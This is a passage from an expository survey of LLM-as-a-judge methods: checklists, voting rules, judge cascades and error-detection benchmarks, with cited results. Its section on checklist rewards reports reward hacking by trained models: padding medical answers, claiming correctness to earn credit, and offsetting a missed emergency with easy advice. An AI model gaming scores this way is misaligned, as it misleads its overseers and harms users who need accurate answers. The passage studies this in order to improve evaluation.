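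Checklist methods have up to four stages. A person or a model writes the questions, and a filter removes duplicate and unsuitable ones. The judge then answers the rest, all in one call or with one call per question. Separate calls stop one answer from influencing the next, but the judge has to process the text again each time. Finally, a program combines the answers.

Suppose a library wants an email of at most 80 words telling readers that it will close at 3 pm on Friday 12 June for repairs and reopen on Monday 15 June. Email A gives the reopening day as Sunday 14 June. Email B has the right dates but doesn't mention the repairs.

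| Question | Weight | Email A | Email B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it say that the library closes at 3 pm on Friday 12 June? | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| Does it say that the library reopens on Monday 15 June? | 100 | No | Yes |
| Does it give repairs as the reason? | 40 | Yes | No |
| Is it at most 80 words long? | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Is it polite? | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Share of "yes" answers | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
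| Weighted score | | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The weighted score is

Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of question i, and aᵢ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". For email A this is 200/300. A stricter rule accepts a response only if every answer is "yes", and it rejects both emails.

### How a checklist can miss an error

With equal weights, the two emails get the same score, although email A sends readers to a closed building and email B only leaves out the reason. Weighting the questions differently gives the emails different scores, but someone has to choose the weights.

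If email A also included a promise to cancel all overdue fines, its score would not change, because no question covers invented promises. A checklist written from the instruction alone has the same gap as G-Eval's steps.

Overlapping questions count the same quality more than once. Adding "Are all the dates correct?" would lower email A's share of "yes" answers to 4/6, or 0.67, for the same mistake. Adding three more questions about politeness instead would raise it to 7/8, or 0.88.

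The judge can also answer a question wrongly. If it overlooks the wrong date, email A gets a perfect score. With 20 equally weighted questions, one wrong answer from the judge changes the score by only 0.05. But one real error in the email also lowers the score by only 0.05, so an email with that error would still pass a cut-off of 0.9.

Treating any "no" as an error avoids this problem but causes false alarms. If a judge wrongly answers "no" to 5% of questions and its errors are independent, a sound response fails at least one of five questions 23% of the time, and at least one of 20 questions 64% of the time.

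### Where the questions come from

Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, present a software library with ten ready-made checklist pipelines based on published methods. They group these by the source of the questions:

- **The instruction.** A model turns the user's request into questions, sometimes with the help of a reference answer.
- **Sample responses.** A model compares responses of different quality and turns the differences into questions.
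- **Reviewers' feedback.** A model converts comments on many texts into general questions, then removes duplicates and selects the most useful ones.
- **Expert-defined dimensions.** Experts name the qualities that matter, such as coherence, and a model breaks each one down into questions.
- **Think-aloud sessions.** People and models explain their thinking while they evaluate texts, and a model groups these remarks into questions.

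Methods that use the instruction or sample responses produce a new checklist for every request. The other three produce one checklist for a whole collection of texts.

TICK, by Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2024), generates its questions from the instruction. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reproduces a prompt based on TICK's template. Under that prompt, the checklist should cover every directly relevant criterion, avoid vague wording and usually have two to eight questions. The criteria can come from the instruction or from common sense about the type of task.

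Zhou and Tan tested their own version of TICK on 100 pairs of answers from RewardBench. GPT-5 mini wrote the questions and GPT-5 answered them. The better answer scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 15. Ties are common with short checklists because five equally weighted questions allow only six different scores. A method based on sample responses had 70 wins, 16 losses and 14 ties. Zhou and Tan did not run GPT-5 without a checklist, so these results don't show whether the questions helped.

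They also used four of the five sources to score 100 replies by authors to reviews of their research papers. The Spearman correlation with the reviewers' ratings was between 0.19 and 0.27 for all four. With only 100 replies, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, found a clearer advantage for using sample responses. In their method, small models answer the instruction, then a larger model lists the ways a response could fail. In a manual comparison on 50 instructions, they preferred these checklists in 56% of cases and those written from the instruction alone in 38%. The largest difference was in how often each question covered only one thing (90% against 68%). On 500 instructions, GPT-4o also preferred the checklists based on sample responses, but rated them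 slightly less comprehensive.

### CheckEval

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) starts from dimensions defined by experts. People divide each dimension into smaller parts and write a few questions for each part. For fluency, one question is whether all words are spelled correctly. GPT-4o then adds questions from other angles, such as whether all sentences are complete, and more specific questions, such as whether names are spelled correctly. A text with a misspelled name fails both spelling questions, so this step can create the overlap described above.

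GPT-4o then filters the list. It keeps a question only if "yes" means better quality, the question fits the dimension and no other question covers the same point. The judge answers related questions together, because asking them one at a time made no noticeable difference in a pilot test. The final score is the share of "yes" answers.

Lee and colleagues compared CheckEval with G-Eval and with the self-explanation method of Wu and colleagues, using 12 judges. These are the average Spearman correlations with human ratings on SummEval:

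| Judge | G-Eval | Self-explanation | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Average of 12 judges | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The checklist helped most where the other methods did badly. For the two judges that already did well with G-Eval, it added only 0.01 to 0.03. On Topical-Chat, the averages for the three methods were 0.48, 0.48 and 0.55.

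Some of the gain may come from the checklist's finer scale. Lee and colleagues ran G-Eval once per text at temperature 0 and didn't compute its usual expected score, so it gave only whole numbers. A checklist of about 25 questions allows about 26 different scores. However, averaging three G-Eval samples made almost no difference in their test on Topical-Chat.

The judges also agreed much more when they used checklists. Across all 12 judges on SummEval, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48 for CheckEval and 0.09 for G-Eval. Agreeing on a yes/no answer is easier than agreeing on a score from 1 to 5, but a large gap remained after Lee and colleagues converted G-Eval's scores to yes or no. Judges often share the same errors, so better agreement does not mean better verdicts.

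When three people answered the checklist questions for 20 summaries, the resulting scores correlated at 0.69 with the original human ratings. So even careful human answers to the checklist did not fully reproduce people's overall impressions.

The QAGS test of factual consistency is the closest to error detection. CheckEval had a higher Spearman correlation than G-Eval for nine of the 12 judges, and for GPT-4o the correlation was 0.59 with CheckEval and 0.18 with G-Eval. But G-Eval gave only a yes/no verdict on this test, while CheckEval gave a graded score, and correlation favors the finer scale. The test also does not show how many faulty summaries each method would flag at a given cut-off.

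Removing duplicate questions and choosing weights mattered less than the email example might suggest. Without the filter, CheckEval's average correlation stayed at 0.48 on SummEval and fell from 0.55 to 0.54 on Topical-Chat. Human annotators wanted to cut one or two more questions per dimension, mostly because they overlapped, but cutting them hardly changed the results. Lee and colleagues also used a fifth of the SummEval ratings to learn a weight for each question, which raised the correlation for two judges and lowered it for the other ten.

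These results are for general qualities such as fluency, where many questions measure nearly the same thing and their exact weights matter little. They provide little evidence about a checklist in which only one question covers a serious error.

### Using a checklist always, sometimes or never

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges need a checklist for every item. It used eight judges, from models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o, on two tasks. In pairwise comparison, the judges picked the better of two answers from LLMBar. In direct scoring, they gave a score from 1 to 5 to each of 250 responses from InFoBench, a test of how well models follow instructions.

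GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways:

- with a basic prompt
- with TICK's prompt, without its examples
- with a prompt that also took possible answers into account
- with half as many questions as the basic prompt produced
- with one and a half times as many
- by revising the basic checklist after criticizing it

The judges answered each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and then gave an overall verdict. No formula combined the answers, so a judge could ignore a "no" that it considered unimportant.

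To decide when a checklist was needed, the researchers first ran each judge ten times without one. In the "sometimes" condition, they used the checklist only if the ten verdicts varied by more than a set threshold. This should limit checklists to uncertain items, but it leaves out any item on which the judge makes the same mistake every time. It also takes ten calls to decide whether to use the checklist.

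In pairwise comparison, selective use of checklists brought a statistically significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B improved with all six types, Qwen2.5-7B with five and Qwen2.5-32B with three. The other four judges had no significant gains. Six of the eight judges performed worst with no checklist.

In direct scoring, none of the 48 combinations improved significantly. One possible reason is the quality of the human labels. Annotators agreed on more than 90% of the LLMBar pairs, but the correlation between experts on InFoBench was only 0.353 for the easy tasks and 0.519 for the hard ones. With such inconsistent ratings and only 250 responses, a small improvement would be hard to detect. The tasks also differ. A judge comparing two answers can concentrate on the questions that separate them, while a judge scoring one answer has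 to decide how much each failure matters.

No checklist-writing prompt was best for every judge and benchmark. TICK's prompt worked best for three judges on LLMBar but worst for Qwen2.5-7B on InFoBench. For GPT-4o, the prompt that had the model consider possible answers worked best on both benchmarks. When the task was to differentiate 2x² + 5x, this prompt produced a question about whether the response reached 4x + 5, while the basic prompt produced one about whether the response applied the power rule correctly. Putting the answer in the question makes checking easier, but if the model that writes the checklist gets the answer wrong, the judge would reject correct responses.

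### Questions that did not track human ratings

Furuhashi and colleagues then took the checklists that had made Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts worse and removed one question at a time to see which questions moved verdicts away from human ratings. Removing a question brought the verdict closer to the human rating for 42.0% of the questions on LLMBar and 40.7% on InFoBench.

This does not mean that four in ten questions were bad. Removing even a harmless question can change the verdict slightly by chance, and about half of such changes would bring it closer to the human rating. Most of the effects were also small.

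When the researchers inspected 204 of the questions that seemed most harmful, they considered 177 (87%) reasonable. About three quarters of these matched criteria in checklists written by people. A question they rejected as too narrow might ask about only a small part of what the instruction required.

Furuhashi and colleagues conclude that human ratings may be inconsistent, because people don't always follow the criteria they would write down. Another possible explanation is that the small judge answered sensible questions wrongly. Removing such a question would improve the verdict even if the question would help a better judge. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it used only one judge.

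### Checklists as training rewards

Developers also use checklist scores to train models. The model writes several responses, a judge scores them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Many developers get this score, called a reward, from a reward model, which is trained on examples of human preferences to score responses.

Viswanathan and colleagues wrote checklists for 130,000 real user requests and gave each question a weight from 0 to 100. Qwen2.5-72B scored each response 25 times on every question, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where code could check a requirement exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, they averaged the program's result with the judge's score. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the response with the higher weighted score in each pair.

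| Training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 |
| Same judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 |

The first three tests measure how well a model meets specific requirements, which is also what the checklist rewards. The reward model did slightly better than the checklist on Arena-Hard, which compares general answers with those of GPT-4. Still, only the checklist improved the model on every test, and the same judge without a checklist made the model slightly worse on all four.

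A method that provides a good training signal may still be a poor judge. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, the checklist method picked the better answer 88.5% of the time, compared with 98.1% for Skywork. On the safety pairs, the figures were 71.4% and 93.0%.

In early experiments, the trained models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues reduced this risk by adding one question to every checklist, with the highest possible weight. The question was whether the response addressed the request directly, without unnecessary material, and in a suitable tone.

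### Meeting the requirements without improving the text

Reward hacking is learning to raise a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied it by training Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. One judge supplied the reward, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the judge's answers to individual checklist items.

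With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Of the medical items that this judge had newly started to accept, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Both training judges made the same kinds of mistakes. In 36% of 53,447 wrongly accepted items, the response met only part of a multi-part requirement. In 35%, the judge accepted something that the response only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. Splitting compound requirements into separate questions might prevent the first kind of mistake, but it would not help with the other two.

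Models can also exploit the judge more directly. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes responses that gained credit by claiming to be correct. At one stage of training, for 41.2% of prompts, all eight responses got full marks, so the checklist could no longer rank those responses.

A more accurate judge did not solve the problem. After training in medicine with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the trained model's response was preferred on 85.8% of prompts when the panel models used the checklist, but without it the same panel models preferred the original model's response on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

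The contents of the checklists may explain this. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a type of formatting. Less than 9% was for making true statements or avoiding something. A model could therefore score higher by adding claims than by getting them right. Mahmoud and colleagues found this pattern afterwards and did not test whether changing the balance would prevent the damage.

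*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of the problem to adding up the checklist answers. In its experiments, Qwen3-4B was trained on medical questions, and an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored its responses for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed checklists like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether a response states clearly that the user needs emergency care.

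| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of the items | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, shorter responses | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of items that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

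With a weighted sum, a model could make up for a missed emergency by adding easy advice. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Changing the weights or shortening the responses helped little. Requiring every item in a group to hold recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without rewording the items. Letting the judge read the whole checklist and give one score did at least as well, so answering each item separately had no advantage here.

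Every trained version remained well below the original model on appropriateness. In writing tasks, however, training on a weighted sum improved the results, and judges without a checklist almost always preferred the trained model.

In a further test, which involved no training, the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again to see how specific changes affected the checklist score. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum score by 7.3 points, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as the score moved when they reworded an answer without changing its meaning.

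## What happened when the three methods were applied to error detection

Most of the evidence for self-consistency, panels and evaluation steps comes from reasoning problems and human ratings. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) tried a simple version of each on error detection. None consistently improved performance.

### The ReaLMistake benchmark

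Their benchmark, ReaLMistake, contains 900 responses, each with an expert's yes/no label for whether it contains an error. GPT-4 wrote 420 of the responses and Llama 2 70B wrote 480, on three tasks:

- **Maths problems.** The model writes a word problem and its solution, following several requirements, such as using only whole numbers.
- **Fact verification.** The model checks every piece of information in a claim against supplied evidence.
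- **Answerability.** The model answers a factual question or classifies it as unanswerable, for example because the question contains a false detail.

Kamoi and colleagues chose tasks where people can agree on what counts as an error. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students labelled the responses, and a second person checked each label. This took about six minutes per response. On a sample of 210 responses, human experts reached an average F1 of 0.957. About 62% of GPT-4's responses and 81% of Llama's contained at least one error.

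The researchers then tested 12 LLM judges, the strongest of which were Claude 3 Opus and the January 2024 version of GPT-4. Each judge saw the task and the response, wrote an explanation and then gave its verdict. The results below are averages over four prompts, for responses written by GPT-4. Each cell gives recall, then precision.

| Judge | Maths problems | Fact verification | Answerability |
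|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 59.5% / 88.9% | 11.9% / 95.0% | 12.6% / 88.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35.9% / 94.9% | 38.6% / 78.2% | 26.4% / 74.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 75.3% / 73.0% | 83.2% / 62.4% | 79.3% / 65.2% |
| Flagging everything | 100% / 62.1% | 100% / 62.9% | 100% / 62.1% |
| Human experts | 81.8% / 100% | 95.5% / 95.5% | 86.4% / 95.0% |

GPT-4 was usually right when it flagged a response, but on two tasks it caught only about one error in eight. Among the 12 judges, models ranked higher on Chatbot Arena tended to have higher precision and, on those two tasks, lower recall.

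Errors are so common here that a judge can again get a high F1 by flagging responses indiscriminately. On fact verification, Llama 2 70B had an F1 of 0.699 and GPT-4 only 0.208, but Llama's precision was no higher than the share of faulty responses, so its flags were no more accurate than random ones. A judge that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.77 on each task, higher than any of the 12 judges achieved on GPT-4's responses.

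Small changes to the prompt could also make a lenient judge strict. Listing "error" before "no error" among the possible verdicts raised recall by an average of 16 or 27 points, depending on the wording of the rest of the prompt. Such changes barely affected the strongest models.

### Five samples from one judge

Kamoi and colleagues tested self-consistency by comparing the majority verdict of five samples at temperature 0.5 with a single answer at temperature 0. They used 50 of GPT-4's responses per task. With GPT-4 as the judge, F1 rose from 0.745 to 0.830 on maths problems and from 0.229 to 0.278 on fact verification, but fell from 0.235 to 0.182 on answerability.

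These changes come from very few responses. The reported recall figures imply that GPT-4 caught three more errors on the first task, one more on the second and one fewer on the third. The same calculation for all three judges in this trial, with the tasks added together, gives these counts:

| Judge | Errors caught, one answer | Errors caught, vote of five | False alarms, one answer | False alarms, vote of five |
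|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 55 of 88 | 54 of 88 | 27 of 62 | 30 of 62 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59 of 88 | 56 of 88 | 24 of 62 | 22 of 62 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 27 of 88 | 30 of 88 | 5 of 62 | 4 of 62 |

In total, the vote caught 140 errors, compared with 141 without it, and there were 56 false alarms in both cases. The trial is too small to rule out a modest gain for GPT-4, since a recall of 30% on 88 errors has a standard error of about five percentage points. But even with the vote, GPT-4 missed 58 of the 88 errors.

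### A vote of three models

The panel consisted of Llama 2 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen 1.5 72B. Each model judged every response with four prompts, and the majority of the 12 verdicts became the panel's verdict. The table compares the panel's recall with the average recall of the three models.

| Responses | Average recall | Recall of the vote | Precision of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, maths problems | 44.6% | 25.3% | 75.9% |
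| GPT-4, fact verification | 48.2% | 28.4% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4, answerability | 39.3% | 17.2% | 60.0% |
| Llama 2, maths problems | 51.6% | 42.2% | 93.1% |
| Llama 2, fact verification | 39.4% | 12.4% | 100% |
| Llama 2, answerability | 22.9% | 0.8% | 33.3% |

The vote lowered recall in all six cases, and in the last case it caught only one of 130 errors. For GPT-4's responses on fact verification and answerability, the vote's precision was about the same as the share of responses that were faulty. On those two tasks, it flagged fewer responses but was no better at picking out the faulty ones.

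When most verdicts on a faulty response are "no error", a majority vote makes the judge less likely to flag it. With five independent samples, for example, a 0.3 chance of a flag falls to 0.163. The vote removes false alarms in the same way, so it suits judges that flag too much, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus flagged too little.

Peng and colleagues found the same effect when a newer judge, GPT-OSS-120B, checked requirements against their coding logs. On about a fifth of the requirements, the judge was right in fewer than half of its nine runs. For these, a single call was right 10.5% of the time, a vote of three 6.5% and a vote of five 4.4%. A vote of all nine was never right, because this group includes only requirements that most of the nine runs got wrong.

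### Four written steps

For the third trial, Kamoi and colleagues added four steps to the prompt. The judge had to read the task, read the response, check whether the response met every requirement and explain each finding, and choose between two closing sentences. People wrote these steps, whereas G-Eval has a model write them. The steps were the same for all three tasks.

Adding evaluation steps raised F1 in 27 cases, lowered it in 44 and left it unchanged in one, across 12 judges and six sets of responses. The largest gain was 0.184, for Gemma 7B, and the largest drop was 0.539, for Qwen 1.5 14B. For the January 2024 version of GPT-4, the changes ranged from +0.061 to −0.070. On GPT-4's own responses, the steps helped this judge catch only two more errors out of 262.

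The steps added little to the original prompt, which already told the judge to check all instructions and requirements and to explain its verdict before giving it. They also didn't point the judge to likely errors, such as a false date in an answerability question. Some of the largest drops may also be formatting failures, because the researchers identified each verdict by searching for fixed phrases, and a weak model that worked through the steps might not have written one.

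### What the trials leave open

Given these trials, these simple versions are unlikely to bring a large, general gain. The trials did not cover debate, evaluation steps written by a model or task-specific checklists. The panel contained only open models that were poor at the task, so the result is weak evidence about panels of strong judges. Chen, Niu and colleagues later tested debate on ReaLMistake, with some success.

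The judges are also old, and reasoning models do better on similar tests. In *BIG-Bench Mistake*, models must find the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning models beat other models of similar or larger size on this benchmark and get near-perfect scores on some of its tasks. On financial documents, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found that reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's F1 for general-knowledge errors from 0.249 to 0.476.

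Only some newer judges have low recall. In the same test on financial documents, GPT-4o flagged too much, in one case treating a correct mention of 2025 as an impossible date. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) had judges look for mistakes in plans for agents that carry out physical tasks. DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 98% to 100% but a recall of 62% to 68%. OpenAI's o4-mini had a recall of 85% to 90% and a precision of 80% to 91%. A developer therefore has to measure both missed errors and false alarms before choosing a voting rule, because the same rule can help one judge and harm another.

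### How many flags should be enough

A majority is only one possible threshold. Take again the judge that flags a faulty response in 30% of its runs and a sound one in 5%, with independent runs. The table adds a threshold of two flags and the precision of each rule:

| Rule | Faulty responses flagged | Sound responses flagged | Precision if 10% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 30% | 5% | 40% |
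| At least one flag in five | 83% | 23% | 29% |
| At least two flags in five | 47% | 2% | 70% |
| At least three flags in five | 16% | 0.1% | 94% |

Flagging a response when at least one sample flags it catches the most errors, but most of the flags are false alarms. Requiring flags from two samples catches more errors than using a single sample, and a smaller share of the flags are false alarms. Requiring flags from a majority of samples misses five errors in six.

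In practice, samples from one model are far from independent. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 verdicts from 28 models. The models checked claims against evidence and judged mathematics solutions, computer programs and answers to questions about common misconceptions. In Li and Hai's statistical model, each judge has a hidden score for each item, and its verdict depends on whether that score passes a cut-off. For repeated samples from one model at temperature 0.7, the hidden scores had a median correlation of 1.00. A majority vote of three such samples did hardly better than a single sample.

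The 83% in the table is a best case. If all five samples always agree, the any-flag rule catches 30% of errors, the same as one sample, and raises no extra false alarms.

Different models overlap less, but still a lot. For open models from different families, the correlation between hidden scores averaged about 0.6. (This measure usually gives higher values than the error correlation behind the two effective votes that Kohli found.) In a simplified version of the model, where all judges are equally accurate and equally correlated, the error rate of an unlimited majority vote is

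Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where p is each judge's accuracy, ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, this comes to about 14%. Adding judges without limit would cut the error rate from 20% to 14% and no further.

Li and Hai chose thresholds by weighing the two kinds of mistake. Their loss is the share of sound items rejected plus κ times the share of faulty items accepted, where

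κ = (share faulty × cost of a missed error) / (share sound × cost of a false alarm)

If 10% of responses are faulty and a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, κ is 1. The higher κ is, the fewer flags it should take to reject a response.

The researchers estimated each judge's error rates on half of the items and tested the thresholds on the other half. The average loss over five values of κ, multiplied by 100, was 60.3 for a majority vote, 52.5 with the best threshold for independent judges, and 50.8 when the calculation also allowed for shared errors. Most of the gain therefore came from considering the costs, which a developer can do with some labelled examples, without modelling the correlations. But many of the errors in these tests were artificial, such as a changed number in a solution, and real ones may be harder to find.

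### Flagging when any judge objects

The any-flag rule has worked well for mathematical proofs, where one error can invalidate the whole argument. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a majority vote on 300 solutions to olympiad problems. Taking more samples kept improving the any-flag rule's results but barely changed the majority vote's.

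Their best method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. On the full set of 1,000 solutions, it raised the share of faulty proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of sound proofs that the model accepted from 92% to 85%. Some of the gain in faulty proofs caught comes from looking closely at short passages, not from the voting rule.

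Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 of GPT-5's apparent false alarms and found that 18 were real errors the human graders had missed, nine of them serious and nine minor. The other two were baseless. For the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were baseless. The any-flag rule is thus much safer with a judge whose individual objections are usually sound. Even then, extra runs can only add flags. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which uses the same rule, notes that recall therefore tends to rise and precision to fall as the number of runs grows.

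In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) applied the rule to panels of different models. The judges checked SQL database queries, and a panel accepted a query only if every member considered it correct. Six open models wrote 492 queries for 82 requests and also served as judges, in every possible panel of one to six members. To label a query, the researchers ran it on ten databases and compared the results with those of a human-written query.

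Each panel's score was the share of correct queries it accepted minus the share of wrong queries it accepted. The best single judges scored just below 0.4. Some accepted nearly every correct query but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. If two such judges made their errors independently, both would accept only about 36% of the wrong queries, which would raise the score to more than 0.6. The best pairs and groups of three improved only slightly on the best single judge, so their members must have missed many of the same errors.

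Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected many more correct ones. Performance depended on a panel's models as well as its size, and adding a weak judge often made a panel worse. The estimates for wrong queries may be imprecise, because five of the six models wrote correct queries for almost all requests. Ullah and Serwadda did not test a majority vote, so their results can't show how much the stricter rule improved on it.

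For larger panels, requiring more than one objection but less than a majority to reject an answer can be a reasonable compromise. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, for example because it suggested a wrong correction. Most single judges caught less than a quarter of the invalid feedback, and a majority vote caught 19.2%. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

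The lower threshold still missed more than two thirds of the invalid feedback. At these rates, only about 36% of the rejected feedback would be invalid, because valid feedback was far more common. The researchers picked the threshold of four using the labelled data, so it may work less well on other data. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

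### Sending uncertain items to a stronger judge

A developer can have a stronger judge decide the uncertain items instead of flagging them. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this with JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no text. If JEV's highest probability reaches a threshold, its verdict stands. Otherwise, GPT-6 judges the item without seeing JEV's verdict.

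In the main tests, JEV judged each pair of answers in both orders. The researchers set the threshold at 0.9 using 96 other pairs. For a later live test on two new sets of pairs, they chose stricter thresholds using 100 labelled pairs from each set.

| Test | JEV alone | JEV, then GPT-6 if unsure | GPT-6 alone | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340 pairs) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
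| JudgeBench (270 pairs) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Live test (570 pairs) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

On RewardBench and JudgeBench together, JEV passed 31.5% of the pairs to GPT-6, including 85% of those it had judged wrongly. The combination was right on 93.4% of pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. It saved much less on the harder tests because JEV was unsure more often. This method mainly preserves the stronger judge's accuracy at a lower price. It cannot correct an error that both judges make, and GPT-6 repeated 15 of JEV's 75 errors on the full set of 350 JudgeBench pairs.

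Confident errors are a more serious problem because the first judge never passes them on, and adding more judges may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at the 12 wrong yes/no verdicts about which JEV was most confident on HealthBench, a test of medical responses. Three other LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 32 of 36 cases, whereas about ten matches would be expected if their errors were independent of JEV's.

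Li and colleagues also tested yes/no error detection, and the results depended heavily on whether the judge had evidence to check the answers against. On 3,000 short answers from the HaluEval benchmark, each with supporting evidence, JEV caught 80.1% of the false answers and GPT-6 caught 79.6%. Many of the apparent misses were labelling mistakes. After a person corrected the labels on a sample of 240 answers, JEV was right on 95.8% and GPT-6 on 98.3%.

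Without evidence, the judges could hardly detect errors. On 200 longer responses, half of them labelled as containing false statements, JEV was right 53.5% of the time, GPT-4.1 mini 54.0% and GPT-5.4 56.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Wrong labels may explain part of the low accuracy, but the judges' average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. JEV's confidence was no higher on its correct verdicts than on its wrong ones, so no confidence threshold could have identified the responses that needed review.
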